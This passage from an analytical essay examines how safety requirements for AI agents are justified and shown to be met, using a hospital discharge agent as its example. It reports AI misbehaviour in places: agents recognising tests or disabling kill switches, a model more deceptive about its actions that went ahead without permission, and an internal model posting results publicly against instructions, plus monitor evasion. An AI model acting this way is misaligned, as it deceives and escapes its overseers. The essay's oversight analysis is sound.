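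Critics also question whether identity is the right foundation. One reader replied to NIST's August post that permissions control an agent's reach but not how the agent uses it. Another, from the security company Hushmesh, argued that agents working across several organisations need a new architecture, not just better versions of existing standards. Several of the critics have products to promote, but the point about reach is sound. The discharge agent needs permission to draft instructions, and it can write 50 mg instead of 5 mg without exceeding that permission. NIST's tenets would help the hospital find out afterwards which agent made the mistake, but they would do little to prevent it. To prevent it, the hospital still needs to require that doses match the settled medication list.

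Those who set the requirements also disagree about whom an agent should be traced to. The tenets trace it to whoever launched it, which on the ward might be a nurse who pressed a button at the start of her shift. SpruceID's chain ends with a responsible legal person, which could be the hospital. CoSAI wants the model's maker, the agent's developer, the organisation that runs the service and the people it acts for to divide accountability before anyone chooses a model. The hospital should record the nurse's name, because investigators will want to talk to her, but it would be unfair to make her answer for a system she didn't choose. A legal person that has money and controls the system is a better final link. CoSAI's division can then settle who repays whom, provided that every patient still has someone to claim from.

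Record-keeping also conflicts with privacy. Organisations that follow the ten incident practices would preserve a great deal of evidence, which for a hospital would include logs containing patients' diagnoses. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this record-keeping with their privacy duties before an incident happens.

### Who takes part

NIST's process is fairly open. Anyone could email a comment on the concept paper, and more than 400 people joined the May workshop on incidents, including some from academia and civil society. But writing a useful comment on access tokens takes expertise and time, which companies that sell identity software are more likely to have than a patients' group. The workshop invitation listed AI developers, service providers, incident responders, critical infrastructure partners, academics, security professionals and government. A hospital might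 attend as critical infrastructure, but no category covered people an agent might injure.

Singapore's list of contributors is broad in a different way, with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei alongside officials, academics and safety organisations, all contributing as individuals. None of the affiliations is a hospital, a patients' group or a trade union. This may explain why the recurring requirements concern access, logs and shutdown, which engineers and security staff deal with every day. The discharge agent's safety depends on clinicians having enough time to read what they sign, but none of the five documents makes this a headline requirement.

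Some of the same organisations are also involved in several of these efforts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had a seat on Singapore's steering committee. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at its May workshop, had an item on "FMF Information Sharing", which presumably refers to the same body. AWS publishes its own principles for agents, and NIST (2026) lists the head of AWS's customer incident response team among the workshop's speakers. Members of a NIST consortium's task group on agents commented on the ten practices before the agencies published them.

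The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) released *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March, while NIST was still taking comments on agent identity. NIST had also separately requested information on securing agents, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) responded on behalf of members that include technology companies, banks and security vendors. NIST's identity project is considering the foundation's OpenID Connect standard, among others. Two other industry coalitions responded to the request from the perspective of companies that use agents, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains.

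Civil society partly overlaps with these circles. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told NIST that many of its topics also had support in industry working groups it belongs to. Its staff also contributed to the Singapore report, and its president, Max Tegmark, sat on the steering committee. This overlap isn't improper, since experts are scarce and developers may find it easier to meet requirements they helped write.

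Overlap among the drafters makes their agreement weaker evidence. The formula for related benchmark tasks gives a rough estimate of the effect. If five documents represent five judgements with a correlation of 0.5 between them, they are worth $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.7 independent judgements. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it probably differs between requirements. Least privilege was standard advice in computer security long before AI agents existed, so its support doesn't depend on these drafters. Detailed rules for agents that supervise other agents have no such history, so a hospital should want to see test results before relying on them.

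## How a requirement is justified

Agreement among the drafters is weak evidence, so the hospital needs reasons it can examine for itself. It needs separate reasons for having a requirement and for setting it at a particular level. For example, a good reason for letting clinicians stop the discharge agent doesn't show whether the agent must stop within one second or five minutes.

Deriving a requirement from a goal or a hazard shows what the requirement protects, but not that the protection is worth the effort and expense, which a developer or a busy ward manager will dispute. To persuade them, the hospital needs an argument whose premises they can check one at a time.

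### Stopping an agent

The argument that people must be able to stop an agent has three premises:

- Nobody can fully verify an agent's behaviour before people use it.
- Stopping an agent that misbehaves limits the harm.
- Keeping the ability to stop it costs less than the harm this is likely to prevent.

Engineers can prove that the sending tool refuses unsigned messages, which an integrator might cite to dispute the claim about verification, but they can only test the language model's choices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, regularly misses failures before deployment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that testing advanced agents for the gravest dangers is difficult in any setting, because a real-world test could do irreversible harm,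 while in an artificial environment the agent might recognise the test and behave well, or behave well until a date after its deployment. The hospital can accept the premise without believing that an agent would wait to misbehave, since testing can also miss a simple misreading of a drug label.

The claim that stopping limits harm is more doubtful, because stopping is itself dangerous in some tasks. Suppose a clerk stops the payer and scheduling agent while it is moving an appointment, after it has cancelled Tuesday but before it has booked Thursday. The patient then has no appointment, and perhaps nobody notices. If an agent controlled an infusion pump, a sudden stop could kill the patient.

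However, the requirement is that people be able to stop the agent, not that they do so. The option makes things worse only if people use it badly, for instance when a nurse panics at a false alarm. Designers can also choose what state a stop leaves the patient in. The scheduling agent could book the new appointment before cancelling the old one, and the pump could hold its last safe rate while a nurse takes over. The requirement should therefore be that people can bring the agent to a safe state within a time that suits the task. If a task has no safe state and nobody could take over, the hospital has a strong reason not to give it to an agent, unless the patient would otherwise get no treatment.

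The cost depends on where the hospital puts the switch. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* warns that advanced agents could disable their kill switches, which would make a stop button inside the agent's software of little use. A switch outside the agent's reach needn't be expensive, because the hospital's IT staff already close the accounts of people who leave and could close an agent's accounts in the same way.

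### Limiting an agent's authority

A stop button can't recall a message that the agent has already sent, so the hospital also has to limit what the agent can do. An agent may misuse any power it has, by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. A power that the task doesn't need adds this risk without any benefit to the task. So if someone can tell which powers the task needs, the operator should withhold the rest.

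This argument is unusually strong where it applies, because an unneeded power has no benefit to weigh against its risk. But tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list the necessary powers in advance. For example, a patient may turn out to need an interpreter when the agent has no access to the system for booking one.

The operator can handle such cases by letting the agent ask for a temporary permission, which a person or a fixed rule grants or refuses. This works if the agent asks rarely. On a ward with 20 discharges a day, a request in one discharge out of 50 gives staff two or three decisions a week, and they can think about each. Three requests per discharge would give them 60 decisions a day, and they would soon approve everything. A hospital that gets that many requests has drawn the agent's normal permissions too narrowly.

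Restricting an agent also makes it less useful, since a power that is unnecessary today may save time tomorrow. Once the hospital counts that possible saving, it has to weigh it against the risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give the example of an agent that is connected to a bank account to make buying things easy, but which could also empty the account. They also warn that operations that seem safe individually can be harmful in combination. An agent with $n$ powers has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to check, which is 15 for six powers and 66 for twelve. A hospital that estimates the risk of each new power separately will therefore tend to underestimate the total risk.

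The integrator may offer to leave the power in place and instruct the agent not to use it. Safety engineers have a general reason to refuse, because people may ignore instructions and guards can fail, but a danger that the designer has removed is likely to stay removed. Ziosi and colleagues describe the order of preference in an international guide to writing safety standards: first make the design inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. Withholding a power is close to inherently safe design, while an instruction in the agent's prompt belongs with the weakest measures.

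### Showing safety before release

The Safer Agentic AI guidelines include the principle that an agent is "dangerous until demonstrated safe". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a hospital doesn't have to show that an agent is dangerous in order to refuse it. The argument runs as follows:

- Before release, nobody knows whether a new agent is acceptably safe.
- Releasing an unsafe agent does more harm than delaying a safe one.
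- The developer is in the best position to produce the evidence.

Developers can rightly object that nobody can prove the absence of harm, since even a long record without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If "safe" meant that no patient could ever come to harm, no agent or pharmacist would qualify. The principle makes sense only if the developer has to show that the risk is below a stated level for a stated use. Without that level, it would either effectively ban agents or just require paperwork.

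Delay can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital is considering a new agent that has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and preventing one injury a month, and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe and causing ten. Releasing it now adds $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ expected injuries a month, so the hospital should wait for better evidence even though the agent is probably safe. If the unsafe version would cause only three injuries a month, release would prevent an expected 0.2 injuries a month, so waiting would do more harm. The principle therefore isn't right for every agent. It is strongest where the harm could be large or irreversible, because then nobody can rely on correcting the agent after release.

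The hospital can also lose less by waiting. It could run the agent alongside its pharmacists for three months without showing anyone the drafts, then compare the results. Patients would be no worse off, and the hospital would learn how the agent performs on the hospital's own cases.

The developer has the model, the test records and the profits, so it is reasonable to make it pay for the evidence. But a developer that gains from a favourable verdict shouldn't also decide that verdict. Requiring the evidence only before release can also be too late. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. The attacks on outsiders in July 2026, for instance, happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Developers should therefore have to show that an agent is contained before they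 connect it to anything outside, and that it is safe for its purpose before they sell it.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face want to exclude one kind of agent altogether. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much the model controls. The last column applies the levels to a hospital.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
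|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a letter |
| Router | Which of the programmed paths to follow | Sends a letter to the pharmacy or the billing office |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Looks up a patient's next appointment |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | The discharge agent |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, by writing and running new code | An agent that writes its own link to the pharmacy's database |

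They argue that the more control users give up, the greater the risks to people. A fully autonomous agent could also override human control, because it can create processes that its guardrails don't cover. After reviewing 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, they find many foreseeable harms from giving up all control and no clear benefit. They conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

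Mitchell and colleagues use the example of a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people caught the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. The example is powerful, but they chose it because human checking worked, and checking doesn't always work on a busy hospital ward. Their review also draws largely on earlier literature, product marketing and news articles, so it shows which harms are plausible but not how often they occur.

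One answer to their argument is that it defines full autonomy inconsistently. The table counts any agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, but the text describes systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The table's definition would rule out even a programming assistant that works on an isolated machine and that its user can switch off at any time, while the text's would rule out only agents that can escape their limits, which few people would defend. It would be better to restrict an agent's power over its own limits. The hospital could require that no agent be able to change its permissions, its logs or the means of stopping it. That requirement would cover a dangerous agent at any level of autonomy.

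A second answer is that autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. An agent that writes code on a computer with no network connection can hurt hardly anyone, while a simple tool call can kill someone if the tool changes medication orders. Mitchell and colleagues can accept this and still hold that more autonomy adds risk, all else being equal, but comparing real agents also requires considering their tools and tasks.

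Mitchell and colleagues cite supporters' proposals that full autonomy could help people understand human intelligence or counterbalance human error, and that artificial general intelligence, which some writers expect to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over any such system. A stronger objection would be that human control sometimes makes results worse. For example, an emergency brake would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval. But engineers set that brake's limits in advance, so it is not fully autonomous in the narrow sense. To refute Mitchell and colleagues, an opponent would need to find a task that an agent can do well only if nobody can limit or stop it, and none of the benefits they discuss clearly depends on that condition.

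### How much risk to accept

Good reasons for having a requirement may not determine how strict it should be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave each less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards it chooses, and they may not notice if it later accepts more risk.

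Many of these companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that measuring ability mainly shows that a harm is possible and often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely. Older industries set thresholds for the risk itself, in several ways.

A *fixed limit* is a number that the risk must not exceed. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

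A second rule often requires risks between two such limits to be made *as low as reasonably practicable*. The duty holder must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. In British safety practice, the usual test is whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

*Cost-benefit analysis* drops that bias towards safety and justifies a safeguard only if its benefits exceed its costs. Finally, the hospital could *compare the agent with people* doing the same task. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one.

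An example with invented figures shows how much these methods can differ. A hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year. Without the agent, its staff make 10 serious medication errors a year. With the agent, the number of errors depends on how many patients' instructions a pharmacist also checks, which takes 10 minutes per patient.

| Patients whose instructions a pharmacist checks | Pharmacist time per year | Serious errors per year | Extra time for each further error prevented |
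|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 8 | Not applicable |
| 1,000 on high-risk drugs | 10,000 minutes | 4 | 2,500 minutes |
| Another 2,000 on many other drugs | 30,000 minutes | 2 | 10,000 minutes |
| All 10,000 | 100,000 minutes | 1 | 70,000 minutes |

The hospital considers it worth 5,000 minutes of staff time to prevent one serious error, and treats a cost of more than three times that as grossly disproportionate. Each method then gives a different answer:

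- Comparison with people requires no pharmacist, because 8 errors are fewer than 10.
- Cost-benefit analysis requires checks for the 1,000 patients on high-risk drugs. The next group would cost 10,000 minutes per error, which is more than 5,000.
- Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable requires checks for 3,000 patients, because 10,000 minutes is still below 15,000.
- A fixed limit of 1 error in 10,000 discharges requires checks for everyone.

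Nobody can argue the fixed limit away when money is short. But the number needs its own justification, and the limit can backfire if it applies only to the agent. Checking everyone takes about one pharmacist's working year. If the hospital can't hire that pharmacist, it has to give up the agent and return to 10 errors a year, even though the agent would have made 8 without any checks. A hospital that adopts a fixed limit should therefore apply it to its staff's procedures too, or explain why a machine's mistakes are worse.

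Comparison with people avoids that result, but if the existing procedure is bad, it becomes a bad standard for the new one. The agent could also make fewer errors overall but harm some groups more, such as patients who speak little English. The baseline can also move. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers compare their models with human performance, with their own previous model or with a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing. Suppose each new version of the agent is allowed to make up to 10 per cent more errors than the last, because the tests can't detect smaller differences. After ten versions, 8 errors a year could become $8 \times 1.1^{10}$, or about 21. The hospital can prevent this by always comparing the agent with the staff's record from before the agent arrived.

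Cost-benefit analysis requires the hospital to state what it is trading for what, but the answer depends on numbers that are hard to defend. If the hospital were willing to spend 10,000 minutes to prevent an error instead of 5,000, checking the second group would break even. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high or some harms are hard to measure. A leaked diagnosis would be one such harm. The method also lets a saving for the hospital offset an injury to a patient who had no say in the decision.

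The hospital would do best to combine the methods. It could set the staff's original 10 errors as a ceiling, reduce the risk below it as far as reasonably practicable, and use the cost of each error prevented to decide which safeguards come first. In the example, this leads to checks for 3,000 patients. Because 2 errors a year is only an estimate, the hospital should also leave a safety margin, as developers should under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The developer shouldn't choose the ceiling. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and for AI, some researchers have proposed panels that include the public.

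### Whether competitors' conduct matters

Companies sometimes argue that the right level for a requirement depends on what their competitors do. The clearest case is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it released a new version of the policy without that commitment.

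Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

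In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

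The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company keeps its existing safeguards, promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publishes safety goals it doesn't treat as binding. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

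Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. A pause would also have credibly signalled that the danger was serious, which might have moved governments to act. They report that some people have lost trust in the company's promises. They came to see the change more favourably as they studied it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

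Anthropic's argument has to assume that one developer's pause would make the others dangerous enough to outweigh the risk it removes. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9 per cent. If one developer pauses and the others don't change, it falls to about 3.9 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe that year only if the risk from each of the other four rises by about a quarter, to roughly 1.25 per cent. That could happen if the others depend on the paused company's safety research, or if they take over its customers and cut corners to keep up. But this is a substantial claim, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

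Other companies can also adopt this argument. Before the change, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If every company may justify its standards by matching the least careful one, a single lapse lowers the standard for all of them.

Whether a requirement should take competitors into account depends on who would suffer the harm. For harms to a product's own users and the people around them, the requirement should stay the same whatever competitors do. If the discharge agent gives a patient a double dose, she is no better off because another vendor's agent is worse. When any of several companies could cause a catastrophe, one company's restraint may achieve little. The required level may then reasonably depend on what the others do, provided that it never falls below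 a fixed minimum, that the company states the conditions for a change beforehand, and that an outsider confirms what the competitors are doing.

The collective action problem is mainly a reason for common rules. Anthropic accepts this and writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic's efforts to obtain stronger regulation seem weaker than its own reasoning requires. A hospital can solve the problem on a small scale by putting the same requirements in its invitation to every integrator that bids, so that none loses the contract for being careful.

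### What expert consensus adds

A hospital manager can't judge for herself whether anyone can fully verify a language model. If many specialists independently conclude that nobody can, she has good reason to accept that premise. Consensus also has a practical benefit, because an integrator that sells to 50 hospitals can meet one shared requirement more cheaply than 50 different ones.

Expert agreement is much weaker support for the level at which a requirement is set. Experts can estimate how many errors a pharmacist's check would prevent, but their knowledge of software gives them no special authority to decide how much staff time should go to preventing an injury. Patients, who bear the risk, and the clinicians who would do the checking have at least as strong a claim to be heard on that question. Even where experts agree on least privilege, as in Singapore's consensus report, a hospital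 has to decide whether its agent may see one patient's chart or the whole ward's.

The fact that a practice is common also doesn't show that it is good enough. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score only 54 per cent even if it matched the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies on each criterion. Their 65 criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and someone could argue that a younger industry shouldn't have to meet them yet. Agreement among the companies wouldn't settle whether it should.

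The hospital also needs the reasons behind a consensus to know when to change a requirement. Suppose researchers find a way to prove that a scheduling agent can never book the wrong clinic. That would greatly weaken the case for having a person watch its bookings, but it wouldn't affect the case for limiting its access to patients' records. A manager who knew only that experts had recommended both measures couldn't tell which to relax.

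## How compliance is shown, and how requirements fail

Justifying a requirement doesn't show that anyone has met it. Before a hospital relies on the discharge agent, it has to convince both itself and an inspector that patients leave with their medication conflicts resolved. Besides providing test results, someone has to explain how they bear on the requirement.

### Building a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case makes a claim, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. It should also list its defeaters, the facts that would undermine it. For example, if a hospital tested an agent on practice charts, a patient readmitted after taking two blood thinners would count against the safety claim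 itself. Discovering that the practice charts were easier than real ones would remove a reason to believe the claim, though it might still be true.

For example, a hospital may require a clinician to resolve every medication conflict before the patient leaves. The evidence can only support a rate, so the hospital claims that on this ward, with the current model, at most 1 in 1,000 discharged patients (an invented figure) leaves with an unresolved conflict.

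The argument is that an unresolved conflict can get through in only three ways: the agent misses it, the patient leaves while the discharge is on hold, or the clinician closes the conflict without settling it correctly. The table's upper bounds are about $3/n$ for $n$ cases without a failure.

| Step | Evidence | Upper bound on failures | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the conflict and places a hold | It missed none in 3,000 practice charts with planted conflicts | 0.1% | The developer replaces the model |
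| The patient stays until the hold ends | Nobody left early in 1,500 holds | 0.2% | Nurses start printing drafts at the bedside and sending patients home |
| The clinician resolves the conflict correctly | A pharmacist rechecked 600 closed conflicts and found no errors | 0.5% | Clinicians knew which cases the pharmacist would recheck |

If one patient in ten has a conflict, the bounds combine as follows:

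$$0.1 \times (0.001 + 0.002 + 0.005) = 0.0008$$

That is 8 patients in 10,000, which is within the limit. More rechecking by the pharmacist could lower this estimate more than further testing would. Testing the agent on 30,000 charts instead of 3,000 would lower the sum in brackets only from 0.8 to 0.71 per cent. If the pharmacist rechecked another 600 closed conflicts and again found no errors, the sum would fall to 0.55 per cent.

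An assessor should still challenge several parts of the case. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the hospital can be only 85 per cent confident that all three hold. The figure of one patient in ten also needs evidence, because if one in five has a conflict, the result doubles and the claim fails. The argument also assumes that the agent is running. When it is out of service, nobody compares the lists, so a conflict can get through in a fourth way.

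### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Researchers suggested safety cases for advanced AI before any developer adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper does not cover companies that build products on other developers' models, such as the integrator on the ward.

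On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, automated graders score a model's attempts at tasks, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

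The documentation would cover three technical areas. *Alignment training* is meant to keep the model from learning bad behaviour, for example by repairing tasks that reward cheating. *Containment* limits what the model can reach, and *monitoring* has to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Some of the details are meant to protect the evidence. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

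The proposal also assigns people to find defeaters, as 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

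Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a bad case. A majority vote would stop it half the time, while individual vetoes would stop it $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5 per cent, of the time. But all three reviewers work for a company that wants to release the model, so the same pressure could sway all of them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

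Outsiders have a limited part in checking OpenAI's arguments. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
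- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on the one about detection, because a clean record means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

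The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a hospital can't use them to judge a finished agent. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described one safety review before internal use and another before public release. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they don't say who would enforce this. Until someone does, each company decides whether its own safeguards are adequate.

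### Arguments that rest on an AI component

The first step of the hospital's safety case depends on a language model finding conflicts. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that anyone can justify much confidence in such a step. They define assurance as justifying a claim that a system will cause certain harms very rarely or never. "Rarely" might mean once in a million uses, and for the most critical computer-controlled systems it typically means less than once in a billion.

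Testing alone can't support figures like these, so engineers also need to understand almost completely how the system works. They can understand a conventional program this well, but a machine-learning model is too opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want designers to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. The tool that refuses to send unsigned instructions is one such guard.

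A guard against missed conflicts is harder to build, because some conflicts appear only in free-text notes, and a program needs AI to read those. Self-driving cars have the same problem, since a guard against collisions needs AI to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of different guards, with simpler systems guarding the AI-based ones. On the ward, an ordinary program could compare the coded entries in the two medication lists, leaving the model responsible only for the notes.

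The integrator could also add a second language model to check the first. If each misses one conflict in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same conflict about one time in 10,000. But if half of the first model's mistakes come from something that also causes the second to miss the conflict, such as an unusual abbreviation, the pair will miss about one conflict in 200, which is only twice as good as one model. A pharmacist or a conventional program would probably be a more useful second check, because their mistakes would have different causes.

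A rival approach tries to make the AI component itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it has merit and that designers can combine the two approaches. Their doubts matter more for stricter claims. A hospital can test whether a model misses at most 1 conflict in 1,000, but a design that needs a limit of 1 in a million should not depend on the model at all.

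Adding guards does not remove the need for good requirements that state what the agent must never do, because a guard can detect an error only if someone has defined what counts as one.

### Evidence of process and evidence of behaviour

Evidence of process, such as policies, staff training records and audits of procedures, shows how an organisation has prepared and managed its work. Tests, logs and incident records are evidence of behaviour, because they show what the agent and the people around it did. In the hospital's safety case, the 600 rechecked conflicts are evidence of behaviour. A certificate showing that clinicians attended a course on automation bias would be evidence of process.

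The Safety Foundational Requirements mostly specify processes. The records of how an agent broke its goals into subgoals, required under goal alignment, are an exception because they show what the agent did.

An inspector can check process evidence before the agent is used with any patient, and it can cover events too rare to observe, such as the evacuation of a ward. It also shows whether someone will notice when things go wrong. A hospital with excellent test results is not well prepared for next year's model if nobody is assigned to read the incident reports. However, process evidence can't establish that the process works.

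An agent's behaviour can disprove a claim of compliance. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without users' permission. The company cancelled the release. Good test results, like good benchmark scores, are less conclusive.

Limited use under close supervision can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but it published them on a public site because a benchmark's instructions called for it. Existing evaluations had not captured this kind of failure. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures,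 and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence, but the set of replays was small, the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, and the company had built the safeguards with these failures in mind. When OpenAI restored limited access, it kept the monitoring in place. A hospital could likewise start with one ward and compare every draft with the patient's chart for the first few months.

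### What developers disclose

Buyers often can't get evidence of how an agent behaves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no published results from internal safety evaluations for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. It could document third-party testing for only three.

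These figures measure disclosure, not testing. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed an absence. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Arora and colleagues cite the index as showing that 23 agents "have no third-party testing", which is a stronger claim than the data support. They later acknowledge that companies may have run internal tests without disclosing them.

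Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 30 developers had evaluated their agents' safety internally and only five of those had published anything. Ten of the 25 developers that published nothing would then have done evaluations. A buyer who assumed that none of the 25 had tested their agents would be wrong about ten of them, but would be wrong about 15 by assuming that they all had.

Process evidence was easier to find. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for fifteen agents and some compliance standard, usually about data security, for all but five. A buyer may learn little from this evidence. For example, HubSpot, which makes the Breeze agents, documents compliance with several standards, including the US health privacy law HIPAA. It also reports that an outside firm tested its security, but doesn't publish the methods or results. A hospital could conclude that HubSpot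 takes data protection seriously, but it couldn't tell how often an agent built with HubSpot's product would make a dangerous mistake.

The published tests may also cover the model but not the whole agent. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety report on the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers risk false assurance from documents about the model alone, because safety also depends on the agent's tools, memory and permissions. If the integrator gives the hospital the model developer's safety report, the hospital should ask for results from the complete discharge agent.

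The index is an imperfect guide to such a purchase because it excludes agents built for a single field, which would rule out the discharge agent, and predates the changes developers made after the incidents of 2026. But the hospital can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the results, so it doesn't have to depend on what companies choose to publish.

### Four ways a requirement can fail

When an agent does cause harm, investigators need to know what went wrong with the requirement that should have prevented it. With the distinction between requirements, specifications and domain assumptions, they can separate four cases:

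- *The requirement was never set.* A leaked diagnosis hurts a patient, and the hospital's requirements covered only medication.
- *The specification did not secure it.* The sending tool refuses unsigned instructions, as specified, but nobody specified that a signature expires when a doctor changes the dose. The patient receives signed instructions that are out of date.
- *A domain assumption was false.* The tool works and its specification is sound, but clinicians sign without reading.
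- *Nobody complied.* The hospital required monthly audits of signed instructions, and no one carried them out.

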